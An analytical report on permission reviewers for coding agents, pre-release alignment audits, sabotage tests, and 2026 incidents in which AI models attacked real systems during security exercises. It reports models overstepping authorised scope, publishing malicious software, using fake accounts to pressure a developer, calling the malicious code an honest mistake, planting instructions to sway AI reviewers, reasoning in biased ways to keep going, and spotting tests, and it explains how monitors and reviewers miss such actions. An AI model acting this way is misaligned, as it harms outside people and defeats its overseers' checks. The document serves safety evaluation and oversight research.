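Anthropic reported in March that auto mode's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a comparison with decisions by OpenAI staff, and caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in a synthetic test.

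Suppose that 1,000 actions reach a reviewer and 5 of them are harmful (an invented share). With Anthropic's rates, the reviewer wrongly blocks 995 × 0.004 ≈ 4 harmless actions and misses 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 harmful ones on average. The table also treats all of OpenAI's 0.9% refusals as mistakes:

| Who decides | Harmless actions blocked, of 995 | Harmful actions missed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage only | 84.6 | 0.33 |
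| Auto mode, both stages | 4.0 | 0.85 |
| Codex auto-review | 9.0 | 0.49 |
| A person, at the testers' rate | Not measured | 4.32 |

About half of auto mode's eight or so refusals would be correct, a much higher proportion than with the first stage alone. But if each miss is independent, at least one of the five harmful actions would go through about 61% of the time (1 − 0.83⁵). The 17% miss rate is uncertain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The rows for the two products aren't directly comparable, since the companies used different test cases and a Codex agent at OpenAI would take roughly 14,000 actions to produce 1,000 for review.

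Reviewing actions makes harm less likely but not less severe. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than skipping permission checks but arguably worse than careful manual approval. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When the request leaves the scope unstated

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, tested this weakness by giving Claude Code 128 deliberately vague tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. Auto mode's reviewer missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Including actions that auto mode never sends for review raised the miss rate to 81.0%. The researchers say that their workload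 differs from Anthropic's and that their results do not contradict the 17%.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks in November to find out why the misses happen. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Across Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions the benchmark counts as out of scope. In 132 of 143 cases, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

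Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the scope, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to a named user and project. The reviewers judged the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | Missed: scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Blocked: scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
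| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger reviewing models brought no comparable improvement. In a common test procedure, showing tool outputs to the reviewer reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated, but did not help when it was unstated, where the miss rate went from 58% to 62%. Information about who owns a file is useful only if the reviewer has also been told whose files the agent may delete, so the benefit of showing it more depends on how well someone has defined the task.

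Stating the scope also changes what the agents attempt. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the added sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that, on other harmless tasks, removing the statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1%.

These results suggest that a clear scope helps more than a cleverer reviewer, but they show the best case. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, which contained exactly the rules the reviewers needed. Real users would have to think of those rules themselves, or their company would have to write them into a lasting policy, as with CaMeL.

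Codex's remaining errors also arose because its reviewer rates how risky an action is as well as how well the user authorised it. In one run with the scope stated, the reviewer blocked all 46 out-of-scope actions that it rated as poorly authorised and high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk. That may suit a user who dislikes interruptions, but it means Codex doesn't always refuse actions outside the task's scope.

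### The reviewers rerun on the 2026 incidents

Both companies had a chance to test their reviewers on real harm after their models broke into outside systems during security exercises in 2026. Neither reviewer was running at the time. Anthropic later applied auto mode to the records of three incidents and concluded that it would have stopped two:

| Model in the incident | Share of actions auto mode would have refused | Anthropic's conclusion |
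|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stopped |
| An internal research model | 7% | Mostly not stopped |

Refusing a recorded action doesn't prove that the agent would have given up, so Anthropic restarted a limited number of runs from the point of a refusal. Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack on the real target. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. Three refusals in a row would have brought in a person.

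In its technical account of the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI reports that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no percentage, so we can't rank the two reviewers on this evidence.

The reruns show that checking actions against the task can catch harm that no hostile email caused, but not how much legitimate work the checks would also have flagged. Anthropic leaves auto mode out of security exercises because it flags so much, including work the exercises require. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on auto-review to stop a model that strategically hides its intent, because its requests may look harmless.

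### Separate duties and a sandbox

Having one model propose an action and another approve it resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's lock with two keys. In September, Jing (2026) tested a stricter version in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. One component drafts each action, a second approves or refuses it, a third carries it out, and a fourth audits the records. The approving component follows fixed rules and contains no language model, so an agent can't persuade it. Each approval is valid once, and only for the exact file it checked.

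Jing assumed that the agent itself was hostile or under an attacker's control, and tried 117 disguised forms of dangerous commands:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 117 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 98.3% |
| Fixed rules on the command text | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four components | 36 | 30.8% |
| All four components and a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else. It also caused all the wrongful refusals (6 of 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1%) because it allowed changes in fewer folders than the rules did.

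The last row of the table comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 with usable results (7.6%) took effect, but they weren't the cases the simulation had predicted. In a paired test of 88 attacks, turning on the real sandbox stopped 45 that worked without it. The study covers one Windows computer, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems, but the paired test is good evidence that the sandbox itself made a large difference.

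A sandbox can also give a reviewer better evidence. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, and in a badly written project it could delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox first and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

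On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a project's tools, harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. But it can't undo a sent email or a payment, so it keeps the network off during its trial runs and reports any attempt to connect.

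## Anthropic's audits of its models and the incidents they missed

Claude Code and Codex review an agent's actions one at a time because nobody can be sure what the model will try next. A company that knew its model's disposition well enough could drop many of these checks, or decide that the model should have no permissions at all. Developers audit each model before release to try to learn its disposition. In 2026 Anthropic could compare its audits with what its models did when they reached real systems.

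### How auditors estimate disposition

Most audits give a model simulated opportunities to misbehave. In Petri, a tool Anthropic released publicly, one language model audits another. The auditing model writes the instructions, plays the user and invents the results of tool calls. If the audited model refuses or says it may be in a test, the auditing model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

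Researchers then read the transcript, including the chain of thought, the text a model writes to reason before it acts. They can also stop a run partway and question the model. Anthropic warns that models don't put all their reasoning into words, and that their answers depend on the wording of the questions.

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes each next word, rather than relying on the model's own account. One of Anthropic's tools turns activations into a paragraph of English, and another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually precede a given word. The paragraphs sometimes contain fabrications and the second tool gives only single words, so Anthropic's researchers trust the model's chain of thought and its answers to questions more.

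### Sabotage tests at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used audits of this kind to find out whether a model would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe how the Institute builds each scenario from four choices:

| What varies | Examples |
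|---|---|
| Aim of the research | Making models less inclined to preserve themselves, or better at mathematics |
| Method | Writing training data, summarising experiments, choosing a monitor |
| Threat of replacement | The research changes the audited model itself, or a different one |
| Autonomy | The model works alone, or helps a user |

For example, a model might have to write training data that would make it less inclined to preserve itself, and it could sabotage the work by writing poor data. To make the scenarios realistic, the team studied the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied its tools. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage. A grading model flagged some runs, but all those that people checked were false alarms.

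UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a larger round of testing, with 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models. Again, none of the models sabotaged the research on its own initiative. The Institute then added a harder test, in which the model takes over a task that another model has already begun to sabotage. The audited model can point out and correct the problem, or continue the sabotage.

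| Model | Sabotage on its own initiative | Continued another model's sabotage | Hid its intent while continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 0% | Not applicable |

The last column covers only cases where the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage, and gives the share in which the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. The continuation test is less direct evidence than the first test because a model may never inherit such a history. But a model could inherit one at a company where several agents share a task, and it would matter a good deal there whether the second agent reports what the first one did.

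### When a model recognises the test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Souly and colleagues measured how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without a chain of thought and 36.3% with one. The early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively.

They also showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which came from a test. When one transcript came from the Institute's own use of Claude Code and the other from a simulation of similar everyday work, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing, but the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios because few people ask a coding agent to do such work. In the later round, too, every model could tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

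Souly and colleagues point out that when a task makes a model suspect it is being tested, the results are less distorted if the same task would also make it suspicious in real use, because it would then behave the same way in both. The opposite danger remains, that a model doing real work mistakes it for a test and acts as if its actions have no consequences.

Better simulations would not solve every problem with auditing. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that current methods might not catch this.

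### Release decisions

Poor results can still lead a developer to withhold a model, as when OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had not checked back before going beyond what it was asked to do. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), and it would probably have run in ChatGPT and Codex. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting its own actions.

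The earlier GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in an OpenAI test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards. In OpenAI's simulation using more than 54,000 of its own Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra also drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The disappointing results for GPT-6.1 suggest that a good disposition in one version may not carry over to the next.

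Shelving a model is a response to predicted harm, and it also limits that harm, since a model that customers can't use has no permissions on their systems. But shelving GPT-6.1 Astra ruled out every task at once, including summarising documents in a sandbox, for which it might have been safe enough.

Developers also give different users different access to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are "the same underlying model". Fable has safeguards that block or limit its actions in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to organisations vetted through Anthropic's verification programmes, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Since both products have the same disposition, the difference in access reflects how far Anthropic trusts the user.

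Vetting users guards against deliberate misuse, but not against a model that overreaches while working for an honest user. If anything, the model's disposition matters more in that case, because fewer safeguards stand between the model and the outside world. Anthropic's four incidents happened with no malicious user and with the cyber safeguards turned off.

### Seven runs that reached the real internet

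The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. One outside partner built all the exercises. The instructions did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

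| Model | Runs | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's data | It used up its text allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in the worst run, downloaded and altered user records | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
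| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software in a public repository, then entered a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the practice machine shut down, then broke into an outsider's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Fifteen outside systems installed the software that Mythos 5 published. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One of the systems leaked a credential, which the model used. The repository removed the package within an hour.

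When Opus 4.6 determined that the exercise had become impossible, it used a command to end the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times during the run.

None of the models was following instructions from a hostile email or web page, so checking where their instructions came from would have revealed no problem. All of them were pursuing the flag as assigned, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. The models had internet access that nobody had meant to give them, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred without it.

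### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had mostly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. A longer investigation found two faults in the models themselves. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

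The evidence of bias is clearest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results of its tool calls from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model without information about the exercise. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the results of only three actions, about 1%, that way. When security companies' scanners installed its software, it described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

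Anthropic also reran the models from points in the original records after changing what they had read:

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went on at about the same rate (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of reruns |
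| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's scope just before the action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Still used the company's system in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | Used it in 23%, nearly always only to read |
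| Opus 4.7 | Added a firm prohibition from the operator | Never used it |
| Research model | Offered a way to abandon the task without penalty | Gave up within four turns of losing its target, every time |

Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real and assumed it was taking part by arrangement with the exercise's organisers. The model therefore responded to information about authorisation but hardly at all to information about what was real. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that coding agents overreach far less when the request states its scope. But the reminder's effect on Mythos 5 faded after the model had worked for a few turns, so such a reminder is a weak limit on a 30-hour task.

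The research model probably stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

Interpretability work gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where it called the environment simulated, there were internal signs that it took the environment to be real. It also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when promised that no operator would read the answer, compared with 13% without that promise. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive and found nothing to show that the model was knowingly dishonest.

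The biased reasoning also misled a monitor Anthropic tested, which reads transcripts afterwards to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's chain of thought led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. This supports the decision to keep the agent's explanations from Claude Code's reviewer. However, the monitor caught the research model's incident mainly because that model had written about the harm it was doing, so a monitor that never sees the reasoning would miss some cases too.

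### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had found milder examples, such as Claude Fable 5 justifying price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

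UK AISI's sabotage tests were no more likely to reveal the problem. Opus 4.7 had the best results of the four models and never continued another model's sabotage, yet it attacked a real company in four runs. The tests are designed to detect a model that works against its assigned task, but in the exercises Opus 4.7 pursued its task too hard. Task length may also matter. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), written after the Institute had its own incident with the model, suggests that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

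The audits also did not clearly distinguish two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one version partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The other version, trained without these tasks, did slightly worse in the audits, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic released this second version because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake, and a later experiment found that adding more of them reduced biased reasoning. Even an audit that covers roughly the right behaviour can therefore be too imprecise to settle a choice between two candidates.

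### The incidents repeated in simulation

Anthropic then built simulations of the incidents and ran eight models through them. In the first scenario, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise is outside the permitted scope. Anthropic measured how often a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second scenario, the model has an ordinary programming or data task that it can't finish without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

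| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on the security exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The models' ranking also changes with the scenario. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the security exercises, while Sonnet 4.6 was worst in one of these two scenarios and near the middle in the other. In a third scenario, based on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, none of the eight models carried out the attack, including Mythos 5, so a company that ran only that test would have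 found nothing wrong with any of them.

The auditing model was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks create such conditions, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models would do harm at work. Whenever a model did severe harm in the security exercise, it had also stated, correctly, that the systems or people involved were fake. Anthropic can't tell how much of the remaining 30% or so is due to a fault in the newer models and how much is due to an unconvincing simulation.

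### What a clean record can prove

An alternative to audits is to watch how a model behaves at work and trust it more as good results accumulate. The value of such a record depends on its length. If a model does harm in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

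(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If UK AISI's 297 scenarios count as 297 independent runs, finding no sabotage shows only that the rate in such scenarios is probably below 1%. Similarly, finding no out-of-scope actions in 100 tests would be consistent with a true rate of 3%.

The invoice assistant example used an invented 1 in 100,000 chance that the model has a harmful aim and empties the account. Supporting that figure with a track record would take 300,000 errands without incident, or about 16 years at 50 a day. After 1,000 such errands, the chance could still be as high as 0.3%. With 50,000 euros at risk, the expected loss could then be as much as 150 euros per errand. Capping the amount at risk at 2,000 euros would reduce that maximum to 6 euros.

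The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If monitoring catches only a fraction *d* of harmful runs, the bound rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*). If it catches one in ten, the 0.3% bound becomes 3%. Missed failures are a realistic concern, because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

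The bound holds only for conditions like those in the record, which is its largest problem. The first search found six harmful runs in 141,000 transcripts, or about 1 in 23,500. In a simulation that reproduced the difficult conditions, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs. Both figures could be accurate, because in most of the 141,000 runs the model had neither an open connection nor a reason to look for one.

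Suppose a model would do harm in 82% of such situations and never otherwise, and that one in a million of its ordinary tasks involves such a situation. It would have a 92% chance of completing 100,000 tasks without a failure, and that record would put the bound at 0.003%. If its owner then moved it to security work where one task in ten involved such a situation, it would do harm in 8.2% of tasks, more than 2,700 times the bound.

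### Autonomy earned by good behaviour

Proposals for earned autonomy give an agent more permissions as its record improves. Under the proposal in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, an agent also loses its access if its reputation score suddenly falls. OpenAI makes a less formal version of the argument in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, telling customers that they can delegate with greater confidence in the model's judgement and citing the 0% result on scope.

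Giving an agent new permissions because of its good record makes that record weaker evidence of how it will behave. An agent that has read mail for a year without trouble has no record of behaving well when it can send payments. A new version of the model raises the same problem, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. A model that was waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave would also have a perfect record until it got one.

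A falling score is more useful than a good one, because a few clear failures are enough to show that a model goes out of scope, and even thousands of successes can't rule that out. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra therefore rests on firmer evidence than a decision to widen a model's permissions after a clean test. But a score falls only after somebody has seen the harm, which may be acceptable when an agent wrongly edits a file but not when it empties a bank account.

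Earned autonomy is easiest to defend when the model version, the tools and the kind of task stay the same, because the agent's record still applies. For example, after an agent has made several thousand correct payments under 200 euros, a company might stop reviewing each payment of that size. The cap would still limit the loss if the record turned out to be misleading.

AI control researchers argue that developers should set permissions as if the model might work against its operators. OpenAI gives disposition a larger role. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the AI news site Transformer, calls the model's underlying alignment "the main lever" for avoiding this kind of harm, with monitoring of the model's reasoning as an additional layer. In the same document, OpenAI concedes that it would probably not notice if the model secretly underperformed on purpose.

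Assuming the worst of every model means that well-behaved models get less done. In the four incidents, that loss would have been small because the exercises were supposed to run without internet access anyway. A working block on outside connections would have stopped these models whether they were hostile, reckless or mistaken about where they were.

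## One test given to seven models: the AI Security Institute's incident

Anthropic's four incidents involved only its own models, which had internet access by mistake. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a similar security test on seven models and gave them internet access on purpose, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. The seven had the same trusted operator and permissions and much the same task, so differences in their behaviour should come mainly from the models.

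### The set-up and the 19 actions

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the Institute wanted to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with an older one. It ran the seven models 122 times in total. In each run, an agent working from a sandbox isolated from the Institute's other systems had to break into the range and find a protected piece of data. The Institute had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards so that it could measure the models' full ability. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it too. The Institute didn't instruct the agents to avoid the internet or to leave real people alone, but it did advise them, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

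On 28 July the Institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. Staff reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs.

Most belonged to one sustained effort by Claude Mythos 5, described in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The model first tried the permitted routes and failed. It then concluded that its target fetched software from GitHub, searched there for a related project, and chose one that belonged to a real developer with no part in the test. It proposed a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When someone else warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the code an honest mistake, pretended to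 correct it, and tried to add it again. The developer never accepted the change, and the model continued until it used up its text allowance.

Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The Institute found no resulting harm, but said only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases. For example, one member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment.

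### Rates by model

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That leaves nine runs for Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | True rates that fit the count (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
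| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to overreach and their runs were independent, Mythos 5 would have at least nine of their ten bad runs less than 2% of the time. The last column of the table also assumes independence, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. If only three of the nine Mythos 5 runs had gone wrong on their own (an invented figure), its rate of bad runs would be 7%, and chance could easily explain the gap between the two models.

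The prompts also differed, and some wrongly put a network off limits that the intended solution had to pass through. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received such instructions in ten runs, a separate count from the ten above, and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven. A task that seems impossible may make a model more likely to go out of scope, but the faulty prompts can't fully explain this behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions. A fair comparison would still need every model to get the same share of faulty prompts.

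The five models that had no incidents averaged about nine runs each. A model as prone to overreach as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time. So although the test is reasonable evidence that Mythos 5 had a problem, it provides very little evidence that any one of those five did not.

### Replays with the facts corrected

In October UK AISI reported replaying the most serious run with simulated tool results, so nothing could reach the real internet. On a long task, the software around a model periodically replaces the older part of its context with a summary. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the summary it would have had just before it submitted the malicious code. The summary used the word "personas" for the real people, so the researchers first replaced it with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the developer's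 account had turned up in a search and appeared nowhere in the task, that an attack would affect real people, and that the developer was not an authorised target.

With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Yang and colleagues found that coding agents stopped overreaching once the request stated their scope. The replays make that finding look less general. Yang's agents read the scope at the start of a short task, whereas in the replays it was one line in a long summary, and the agent already had an attack under way. UK AISI acknowledges that the summary is also a weaker place for a rule than the operator's own instructions.

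The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the target. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change when it resumed the task. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also often attacked in conditions where they gave that answer. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The mismatch between the models' answers and their behaviour depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear mismatch only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

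A model's answers are therefore poor evidence of what it will do during a task, but they might be more useful as a check. A host that put the question to a separate copy of the model before each consequential action, and acted on the answer, would have caught many of these attacks, provided the copy had the relevant facts.

When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. In 90% of its answers it cited a project file containing instructions for Claude, which any programmer who uses Claude might have. In 12% it argued that a clock showing 2026 meant the world was simulated, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The researchers listed 15 such arguments, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. In a further experiment, they repeated the question after every turn of an attack, and Mythos 5 became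 more likely to call the developer simulated as the attack went on. A second model examined the tool results and found net evidence for a link between the developer and the exercise in only 1 of 25 runs.

### A hundred simulated challenges

UK AISI wrote 100 simulated security challenges and gave them to eight models, two to five times each, to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one run. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not try.

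| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
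| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 again had the worst result, this time over 500 runs that could not influence each other, so its result in July was probably not due only to shared accounts. GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it mostly gave up because it saw no workable way to attack, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might find one. Opus 4.8 also scored zero, but that figure may be too low because in 153 of its 200 runs it filled its context before using all the turns allowed.

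The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may be part of the reason. UK AISI doesn't confidently attribute the improvement to training, because the newer models also recognised much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. If the newer models behave well partly because they suspect a test, the table understates how often they would misbehave on a real job.

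Other tests of the same models give very different figures. In Anthropic's simulations of its own incidents, Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 33% of security exercises, about a hundred times its rate in this test. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and was trying to provoke it. Even so, a company that had seen only one result would have misjudged the other.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better than its GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own test of staying within an authorised target. Yet AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which covers tests before Astra's release, found that Astra attacked more often than Sol. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks were still out of scope, but the result is hard to interpret because Astra might act differently if it believed the tool results were real.

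### Anthropic's assessment and the outside review

Anthropic published its analysis of the July incident the same day as the Institute. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic judged the main case about as serious as the earlier one in which Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. The model had departed somewhat less from its task this time because it had tried the permitted methods first.

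Anthropic also read the records of the other eight Mythos 5 runs. In six, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to embed instructions that would sway the reviewer. An agent could try the same thing in products such as auto mode and Codex's auto-review, in which a second model approves the agent's actions. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the reviewer, although hiding them doesn't help if the instructions are in the code itself.

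In follow-up tests, models that recognised the harm early attacked less often, but once they had begun an attack they almost never stopped. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) also reports that the model resisted stopping. A check on the first step out of scope, such as opening an account under a false name, is therefore likely to be more effective than a later warning.

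Both analyses come from organisations with a stake in the result, since one built the model and the other ran the test. In October UK AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

### What each basis would have shown beforehand

Checking the source of the agent's inputs would have given no warning, because the Institute itself had written the instructions and no hostile email or web page had diverted the agent. The later agents that followed messages on GitHub are a partial exception, because those messages came from a public site and had no authority.

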